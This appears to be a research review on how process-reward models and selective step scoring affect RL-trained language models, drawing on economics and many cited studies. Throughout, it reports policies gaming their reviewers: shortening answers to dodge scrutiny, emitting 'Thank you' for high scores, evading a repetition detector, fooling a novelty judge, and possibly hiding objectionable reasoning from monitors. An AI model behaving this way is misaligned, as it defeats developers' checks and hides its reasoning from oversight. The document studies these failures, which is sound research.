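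Economists studied a similar problem decades earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay a worker with several tasks when only some can be measured. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expect teachers paid this way to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

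In the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The best bonus rate for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of unmeasured effort lost for each extra unit of measured effort. If an extra hour of test practice is worth 1 and displaces half an hour of other teaching worth 2 an hour, the result is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The best bonus is then zero, even if the test measures the basic skills perfectly. If practice displaces more than that, the formula gives a negative bonus.

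Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result for a builder remodelling a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without that attention. If the owner offered a bonus for punctuality, the builder would put all their effort into finishing on time, so a fixed wage is best. The proof assumes that the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the owner asks.

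In a selective mixture, the scored steps are the measured task. Effort is not a personal burden for the policy, but it has a limited number of words or tool calls, so using them on scored steps can leave fewer for the others. The theory predicts that a larger step reward will shift the policy towards whatever the reviewer scores.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found this pattern in a model trained to edit video. With a fixed weight on step rewards, the model late in training kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before producing a final result. Its step reward rose while its outcome reward fell. Reducing the weight to zero between the 20th and 30th updates prevented the decline. With this change, the average score on three types of task was 0.568, close to the 0.559 from outcome rewards alone. On a fourth type, Fine Cut, training improved the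 score by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for outcome rewards alone.

Web agents can have the same problem. According to the practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026), agents rewarded for each step kept filling in form fields and never submitted the form. But withholding all step rewards until the agent submits gives an agent early in training no signal, because it fails every time. The guide recommends keeping safety rewards on even in failed attempts, rewarding progress only when a program confirms it in the state of the page, and rewarding extras such as efficiency only when the agent reaches the goal.

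The economists' remedy of a fixed wage does not carry over to training, because a policy that gets the same reward for every attempt learns nothing, while a builder on a fixed wage still does some careful work. Restricting competing activities, which Holmstrom and Milgrom note employers can do instead of paying more for the desired one, carries over better. Developers can set a hard limit on an agent's tool calls or ban certain actions.

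### How policies have avoided review

The 2025 study *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* trained a model on mathematics problems with diagrams and charts, comparing ordinary GRPO with two versions that added PRM scores. One version added the average step score to the outcome reward, and the other gave each step its own score. Both ended up less accurate than ordinary GRPO on 500 test problems, and their solutions became shorter, with fewer steps.

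The paper describes these models as giving cautious analyses and brief answers that "sidestep PRM scrutiny". In one example, three neighbouring angles are in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4, the bisectors of the first and last are 84° apart, and the question asks for the first angle. The model's first three steps only restate the given facts and announce a plan, so they contain nothing to mark wrong. All the real reasoning is in the fourth step, a short line that multiplies 84° by 2/9 and gets about 18.7°, although the right answer is 28°.

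The researchers attribute the policy's brevity to the PRM's training labels. The labels marked steps after a first error as wrong, so the PRM learned to give late steps low scores, which a policy could avoid by stopping early. The PRM scored every step, so the study shows a policy adapting to biased scores. This makes it plausible that a policy would also adapt to unscored steps, but doesn't prove it.

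Other PRM-trained policies have also changed the shape of their solutions. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared each attempt's step rewards with the average reward per step in the rest of the group. This put solutions with many steps at a disadvantage, so the policy learned to write everything as one very long step, which defeats the purpose of step-by-step review. In other runs, the policy wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM, which read from left to right, scored these replies highly without accounting for the lack of a solution after them.

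*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule that gives some steps no training signal, which makes it the closest of these experiments to abstention. A PRM first evaluates the whole solution, which produces an overall advantage. Steps the PRM rates correct receive that advantage only if it is positive, steps it rates incorrect receive it only if it is negative, and all other steps get zero. Training with this rule gave an average accuracy of 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% when every step received the overall advantage.

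Without an added penalty on the number of steps, however, the solutions kept getting longer. The PRM had trouble checking long solutions and marked few steps wrong, so the rule hardly ever removed a bad step from a well-scored solution. Training exploited a weakness in the reviewer here too, although the policy trained on diagrams had done so by writing less. More generally, penalising reasoning that a reviewer reads can lead a model to leave objectionable content out of that reasoning.

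### Where the outcome reward still applies

Defenders of abstention can reply that the outcome reward still applies to unscored steps. If an unfamiliar step leads to wrong answers, training discourages it without anyone having to understand it. The strength of this reply depends on whether anyone can check the answer.

| | Familiar step | Unfamiliar step, reviewer abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Result checkable** | Holds, and the reviewer also catches flaws | Holds for flaws that lead to wrong results in training |
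| **Result not checkable** | Fails, but the reviewer can still catch flaws | Fails, leaving only the default value and any audits |

Suppose a correct result in the illustration is worth 3. Compared with the familiar sound step, the unfamiliar flawed step lowers the chance of a correct result by 30 percentage points, and the unfamiliar sound step raises it by 30. With d = 0, the flawed step's total falls from −0.18 to −1.08, and the unfamiliar sound step's total rises from 0.06 to 0.96, just above the familiar method's 0.90. The outcome reward separates the two unfamiliar steps, which no default value could do.

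Cheng and colleagues found that verifying answers for even a small share of problems helps. They trained one policy on PRM scores alone and another on PRM scores plus verified answers for about 800 of 8,000 problems. The first began to exploit the PRM after 270 training steps, while the second trained about as stably as a policy with verified answers for every problem. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 49.3% for the first and 53.3% for the second. Nearly all of that difference came from one small contest, AMC 2023, so the gain in stability is better supported than the gain in accuracy.

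Checking only the result still misses flaws that leave the answer unchanged, like the sign errors in the lucky trajectory. In one solution from the study of diagrams and charts, the model writes "Let me guess" and then guesses that a triangle's perimeter equals the length of a certain line. The guess is right, so an outcome reward alone would reinforce it. To address this, the researchers halved the reward for a correct answer if the PRM's score dropped by at least 30% from one step to the next. With this rule, training improved average accuracy by 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for ordinary GRPO. But the rule makes the reward depend on the PRM's judgment again, so a sound but unfamiliar step that causes such a drop would also halve a solution's reward.

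The outcome reward also misses flaws that rarely cause errors during training. Yang and colleagues studied Search-R1, a search agent trained only on whether its answers were right. In its training data, the first passage that states an answer is usually reliable, so trusting it rarely leads to a wrong answer. When the researchers planted eight reworded copies of a false claim, the agent switched to the false answer on 66% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, slightly more than the figure of about 61% for the model it was trained from.

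Verifiers can fail too. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on step rewards, one run collapsed within five updates after the verifier began accepting long, repetitive solutions with correct answers. The team tried giving such solutions no reward, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed. If a policy can influence the check, as in multi-step hacking, the outcome reward favours the flaw. In the illustration, an unscored flaw increases the expected reward once it raises the chance of a "correct" result by more than 36 percentage points, compared with 50 for the same flaw in familiar form.

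When no one can check the result, as with long-range forecasts or policy advice, the default value is a poor substitute for a check. A default of zero favours disguised flaws, while −0.6 penalises sound new methods. A designer could therefore set the default to the group average where a reliable verifier checks the result, and to a negative value, with frequent audits, where nothing does.

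## Whether selective step review makes room for unfamiliar methods

Leaving unfamiliar steps unscored helps new methods only if reviewers reject sound steps because they are unfamiliar, and if a policy that no longer faces those rejections finds new methods or at least keeps the ones it has. The evidence on both points is indirect.

### How often reviewers reject sound steps

For *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a test from 2,995 flawed solutions to mathematics problems. They started with solutions in which a language model had approved every step, then had GPT-4o insert an error of a chosen type. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two measures for an older test, PRMBench. The table shows some of the results.

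| Reviewer | Test | Correct steps judged correct (%) | Faulty steps judged faulty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Socratic-PRMBench | 22.7 | 93.0 |
| Math-Shepherd | Socratic-PRMBench | 73.3 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Socratic-PRMBench | 90.8 | 42.9 |
| o3-mini, a reasoning model | Socratic-PRMBench | 82.6 | 69.0 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | PRMBench | 95.4 | 30.7 |
| GenPRM-7B | PRMBench | 52.3 | 73.9 |

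Much of the difference between the PRMs comes from how lenient they are. Skywork's rejects more than three quarters of correct steps, so a policy trained on its scores would lose reward for ordinary algebra. Qwen's accepts 90.8% of correct steps but also more than half of the faulty ones. Even 90.8% is low for long solutions, because if its mistakes were independent, it would accept every step of a correct ten-step solution only 38% of the time.

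Agrawal and colleagues trace the leniency to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are, because most failed solutions contain several good steps. A PRM trained on such data tends to label steps correct. They retrained a PRM to rank a correct step above a faulty one at the same point in a solution, and the share of faulty steps it accepted on PRMBench fell from 69.3% to 47.1%.

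They also prove that wrongly accepting a solution does more lasting harm than wrongly rejecting one when a reviewer picks from many sampled solutions. Suppose 20% of the solutions are correct, and the reviewer accepts all the correct ones and half of the wrong ones. Its pick is correct 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33% of the time, however many solutions it reviews. A reviewer that rejects some correct solutions but never accepts a wrong one will eventually find a correct one.

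That result treats all correct solutions as interchangeable. A reviewer that accepts every familiar solution and rejects every unfamiliar one would satisfy it, even though the unfamiliar method would never win. Training increases this disadvantage. Agrawal and colleagues use a standard formula for the best policy when a penalty keeps it close to the original model. The formula multiplies each step's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the step's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to one. With β = 0.2, a familiar step scored 0.9 becomes about 55 times as likely as an unfamiliar step that was originally just as likely but scored 0.1.

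### Difficulty, reasoning pattern and novelty

These error rates cover correct steps in general, and the rates for unfamiliar correct steps might be higher or lower. To find out, a study would have to vary novelty, meaning how much a method differs from those the reviewer trained on. Researchers have more often varied difficulty (how often solvers fail) or reasoning pattern (the kind of work a step does).

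An easy problem can have an unusual solution. In the fraction problem, a solver could write 2/5 as 2k/5k. The denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, so 5k = 6k − 7, which gives k = 7 and a numerator of 14. A hard olympiad problem may be solvable with a long calculation using only standard techniques.

*VeriGate* plots the product of a PRM's step scores for right and wrong answers on datasets of varying difficulty. The two groups separate fairly well on MATH-500, but many solutions with right answers get low products on OlympiadBench and especially on the DAPO-MATH set. This could be because the PRM gives low scores to unfamiliar methods, but there are more ordinary explanations. The product shrinks as a solution gets longer, so thirty steps at 0.95 each give only 0.21. Some of the right answers may also rest on bad reasoning, as in the lucky trajectory, in which case a low score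 is appropriate.

Li and colleagues varied the reasoning pattern and the type of error. Their six patterns include decomposition, which breaks a problem into parts, and integration, which combines earlier conclusions. Qwen's PRM scored close to 80 for integration but below 60 for decomposition on a combined measure of how well it recognised correct and faulty steps. Li and colleagues suspect that the training data contain too few examples of the lower-scoring patterns. If so, this is some evidence that PRMs judge unfamiliar reasoning less accurately, since a pattern that is rare in training is in one sense unfamiliar.

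The position of the errors could also explain the gap. The first error came at step 3.0 on average in the decomposition problems and at step 7.2 in the integration problems. The same PRM tends to place errors later than they occur, so it may have done badly on decomposition because the errors came early.

Agrawal and colleagues compared reviewers and ways of training them, so their results don't isolate the effect of unfamiliar methods either. BayesianPRM's test on an unseen problem set came a little closer, but the solutions to those problems may still have used familiar methods.

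Some wrong rejections have nothing to do with novelty. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes a PRM, trained on sampled continuations, that gave a low score to a correct conversion of the base-three number 212 to 23 in base ten. It also gave a high score to the claim that 481 is prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. A selection rule that exempts only unfamiliar steps would correct neither mistake.

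### What outcome-only training does to the range of solutions

The outcome reward still influences steps that nobody scores, so policies trained on outcomes alone give some idea of what a policy would do if fewer of its steps were scored.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts.

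A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose an untrained policy solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 1%. Training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90%, but the rate on the second falls to zero because the policy rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

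Lucky answers could inflate pass@k, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. The untrained model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with valid reasoning in at least one solution.

Outcome-only training risks losing rare solutions, but later results show that this doesn't always happen. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models on outcomes and found that average pass@256 fell by only 0.5 percentage points. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, found that every trained version of one 7-billion-parameter model beat the untrained model on three contests, even with as many as 1,024 attempts.

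*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) explains mathematically how variety can disappear even when no reviewer rejects it. In GRPO, two correct solutions to the same problem get the same advantage, so on average training keeps their relative frequencies constant. But each update uses a small random sample. A method that appears in 1% of attempts is missing from 92% of groups of eight, and in those groups training can only reinforce other methods. The rare groups that include it offset this on average, but in any one run the method's share drifts at random, much like the frequency of a gene variant that neither helps nor harms. If the share reaches zero, the policy no longer produces the method, so training can't bring it back.

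The effect of selective review on unfamiliar methods depends on the training algorithm. STaR, which repeatedly trains a model on its own correct solutions, favours whichever correct solution is already more common. The logarithm of the ratio of two correct solutions' shares grows at a rate equal to the difference between those shares. If a familiar method makes up 90% of the correct solutions and an unfamiliar one 10%, the rate is 0.8, and it rises as the gap widens. Leaving the unfamiliar steps unscored would remove a reviewer's bias against them, but STaR would still favour the familiar method.

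Tighter supervision may also narrow the range of solutions a model considers. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) compared methods that reason in internal vectors instead of words. It found that those with weaker supervision of intermediate reasoning kept the most possible solutions open, while the most strongly supervised method kept the fewest. Weaker supervision also made shortcuts more likely. The methods differ in other ways, so supervision may not account for the whole difference.

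### Paying for variety among correct answers

If neither step review nor outcome rewards protect rare methods, designers can reward variety directly. *DRA-GRPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides each solution's reward by its total similarity to all solutions in the group, including itself.

Suppose that in the group of seven familiar correct solutions and one unfamiliar one, the familiar solutions have a similarity of 1 to one another and 0.5 to the unfamiliar one. Their rewards become 1/7.5 = 0.13, and the unfamiliar solution's becomes 1/4.5 = 0.22. GRPO turns these into advantages of −0.38 and +2.65, the exact reverse of the advantages when a reviewer gave the unfamiliar steps low scores. But an unusual solution that made two sign errors and reached the correct answer by luck would also get +2.65.

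Hu and colleagues' method, DIVER, adds a capped diversity bonus to correct answers only. It measures diversity either by differences in wording or by the share of a solution's equations that appear in no other attempt in the group. The restriction to correct answers was necessary because, when the team also rewarded diversity in wrong answers, the policy increased its bonus by writing longer and longer solutions, and accuracy collapsed.

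The paper presents the bonus as potential-based shaping, which guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but that guarantee doesn't hold here because the potential isn't zero at the end of a solution. The method couldn't work if it did hold, because a bonus that favours variety must change which correct solution earns the most reward.

DIVER raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.7% for a variant of GRPO to 42.3% with the wording bonus and 43.0% with the equation bonus. These scores don't show whether it produced more methods. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, retrained smaller models with DIVER and counted the distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions to the same problem. GPT-5.2 grouped the solutions by approach, and it agreed with human labels 85% of the time in a check on 80 pairs of solutions.

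| Training | Approaches per 16 correct solutions, 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DIVER, wording bonus | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equation bonus | 1.88 | 1.57 |
| Bonus from a judge of approaches | 1.43 | – |

Outcome rewards reduced the number of approaches, and in three of four cases DIVER reduced it further. About 80% of the late gain in varied wording came from solutions that used the same approach but looked different. Over the same training, GRPO raised the 3B model's pass@32 on olympiad problems from 60.3% to 64.4%. A policy can therefore solve more problems while using fewer methods on each, so a higher pass@k does not prove that its methods are more varied.

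Lee and colleagues then tried rewarding approaches directly. A language model judge grouped the correct attempts, and each attempt earned a bonus of 1/√n, where n was the size of its group. The policy ended with 1.66 approaches by that judge's count, slightly fewer than under GRPO, and only 1.43 by the independent judge's count. It had learned to write solutions that one judge counted as different approaches. A selection rule that exempts steps because a model classifies them as unfamiliar could have the same problem, since the policy could learn to write steps that the model classifies that way.

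### When outcome rewards teach a new procedure

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest evidence that training can go beyond what a policy could already do. Sun, Cao and colleagues turned an old puzzle game, Manufactoria, into a small programming language that no model could have seen. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a tape of coloured symbols only if the tape contains a certain sequence. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each.

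Training with a pass/fail reward didn't work at first because every attempt failed, so no group of attempts provided a training signal. The team therefore began with partial credit, rewarding the share of test cases that a program passed. This alone hardly ever produced a complete solution. But when they then switched to the pass/fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps before rising suddenly, and the trained model solved the whole family of problems.

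The partial credit came from running the finished program, so nobody had to approve its method. VeriGate's gate also supplies a signal when every attempt fails, but it relies on a PRM's scores for the steps. Where a finer measure of the result exists, it can supply that signal without penalising an unfamiliar method.

The recipe failed on a harder family of the same puzzles, where partial credit rose a little and then stalled. In a separate test, models learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. They could combine skills they had learned separately, succeeding on 60% to 70% of some combined tasks. But their success rate stayed near zero on cases that needed a qualitatively different solution, such as a ball in a perfectly periodic orbit. Unfamiliar methods like move 37 are closer to these cases than to the combined tasks.

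Cai and colleagues expanded their models' range in another way. In each of three rounds, they picked ten problems that the model first solved after slightly more than 32 attempts and ten that were just beyond what it could solve in 256. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these 20 problems, then returned to outcome rewards. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 percentage points above that of the untrained models. The teacher already knew the methods that were new to the policy, so a reviewer as knowledgeable as the teacher could have scored them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a policy can surpass its reviewer.

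### Checks that ignore familiarity

Choosing between protecting new methods and catching bad reasoning is hard because most reviewers judge steps partly by their resemblance to familiar ones. A formal proof checker instead accepts any step that follows from the definitions and results already proved, and rejects all others. It would accept both the usual solution to the fraction problem and the one with 2k/5k, and it would stop at the lucky trajectory's first sign error. With such a checker, developers can score every step without exempting unfamiliar ones.

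According to Andreas Maier (2026) in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*, OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the Fourier transform, a basic calculation in signal processing, requires about n√(log n) operations in the standard linear-circuit model. This is fewer than the n log n of the usual fast algorithm, and the result has a machine-checked proof in the proof language Lean. An expert with years of experience of the usual algorithm might well have distrusted an early step towards a faster one, whereas Lean would check only whether the step was valid.

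Even with formal checking, a person has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. A good idea with a gap in it fails until the policy fills the gap. An unfamiliar method may also need definitions that no existing library contains, so it can take longer to earn any reward. Formal checking also can't distinguish a useful valid step from a pointless one.

*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses a symbolic solver to judge deductions in logic puzzles. It rewards deductions that are new and fit the final solution, and penalises the policy for contradictions. When the solver's verification isn't available, the attempt keeps its accuracy reward and small rewards for format and for being readable by the solver. This makes the method a selective mixture with an unusually reliable reviewer, although a new deduction in a puzzle is much more modest than a new method.

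Some results are easy to check even when nobody has followed the reasoning. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps from n numbers to n numbers. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map must undo the first.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao discussed a counterexample, found with the AI model Fable, that disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions. One can confirm such a counterexample by expanding the determinant to check that it is constant, then finding two different inputs that the map sends to the same output. Tao noted that this one is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

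For a problem like this, a developer could leave the whole search unscored without any danger of rewarding a false result, because a counterexample is easy to check. But a policy that almost never finds a counterexample almost never gets a reward to learn from, as with the Manufactoria puzzles, and there is no obvious way to give partial credit for a half-finished counterexample.

### Open-ended work

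No proof checker can go through the steps of a research plan, and the plan's results may take years to arrive. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter agents to write research proposals from the titles of funded projects. An agent could search the literature, stage a debate or challenge an assumption, and it chose how adventurous to make each action.

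A language model set the outcome reward by scoring the finished proposal for distance from earlier work, feasibility and relevance. In some runs, the team averaged this with a process reward that scored each action for opening a new direction and for contributing to the final proposal. They also trained two simpler agents, one that could not choose how adventurous to be and one whose choice only made its wording more random. Other models compared each proposal with a reconstruction of the funded one.

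| Agent | Reward | Judged more original than the reference (%) | Predicted to have more citations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | Outcome only | 56.3 | 29.9 |
| Full agent | Outcome and process | 61.6 | 26.2 |
| No choice of adventurousness | Outcome only | 46.6 | 24.9 |
| No choice of adventurousness | Outcome and process | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| Choice affects randomness only | Outcome only | 19.8 | 11.5 |
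| Choice affects randomness only | Outcome and process | 13.3 | 10.4 |

Scoring the full agent's steps made its individual proposals more original but less varied as a set. They covered the equivalent of 6.0 out of seven kinds of research idea, down from 6.6. The process reward explicitly favored new directions, so its effect is weak evidence about the effect of a reviewer who checks for errors. The same reward severely harmed the second agent's results.

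Original proposals could also have flaws. For a project on video lectures, the agent trained with both rewards proposed planting deliberate mistakes for students to find. Kargupta and colleagues call the idea distinctive, but they also found unverifiable numerical claims in the proposal. Even the outcome reward gave familiar methods an advantage, since a plan could score well on feasibility by using methods with a precedent.

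More structured training doesn't always reduce variety. *Structure Liberates* (2026) compared models trained to plan research towards a known result with models trained on open-ended planning. Each model wrote five plans from each of 100 sets of cited papers. In all eight model families, the models trained towards known results wrote more varied plans by all four measures. However, these measures compare wording and meaning, and Lee and colleagues found that, in mathematics, such measures often count rephrasing as a new approach.

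If a selection rule skips an unfamiliar step in this kind of work, the only remaining check is someone's opinion of the finished plan. That person may be no better at judging the method than the reviewer who abstained.

### An experiment that would separate sound from unsound novelty

Kargupta and colleagues' comparison comes close to the experiment that the debate needs, but it has no version with selective review and doesn't sort unfamiliar ideas into sound and unsound ones. An experiment on mathematics problems could do both:

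1. Choose a technique that solves problems which also have standard solutions. Remove every solution that uses it from the reviewer's training data.
2. Teach the policy the technique from a few examples, until about 10% of its attempts use it soundly and another 10% use it with an error that leaves the answer right. The rest use standard methods.
3. Train one copy of the policy on outcomes alone, one with every step scored, and one with the reviewer's doubtful steps left unscored. Keep the problems, the verifier and the number of attempts the same.
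4. Train a fourth copy that leaves the same number of steps unscored but picks them at random. This shows whether the selection rule matters or only the amount of scoring.
5. Have experts who don't know which copy wrote a solution sort the correct answers into familiar, sound unfamiliar and unsound unfamiliar ones.

The comparison between selective and full review would then bear directly on the dispute:

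| Sound unfamiliar solutions under selective review | Unsound unfamiliar solutions under selective review | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| More common | No more common | The rule protects new methods without hiding errors |
| More common | More common | The rule protects whatever the reviewer doesn't recognise |
| No more common | More common | The rule mainly lets errors escape |
| No more common | No more common | Skipping the steps made little difference |

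The share of familiar solutions matters too, because a rule could make unfamiliar methods more common by rewarding them more than standard ones. Each version would need several training runs, since a method that starts at 10% can disappear by chance under GRPO whatever the reviewer does. A second set of runs could replace the verifier with a judge's opinion, to see how much of any benefit depends on a checkable answer.

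This design tests whether a policy keeps an unfamiliar method it already has. To test whether it can invent one, researchers would skip the second step and choose problems that the policy never solves in, say, 128 attempts. They would then count the runs in which the technique, or another sound method outside the reviewer's training data, appears at all. Judging by the evidence from Manufactoria, it could take several hundred training steps for any such method to appear.
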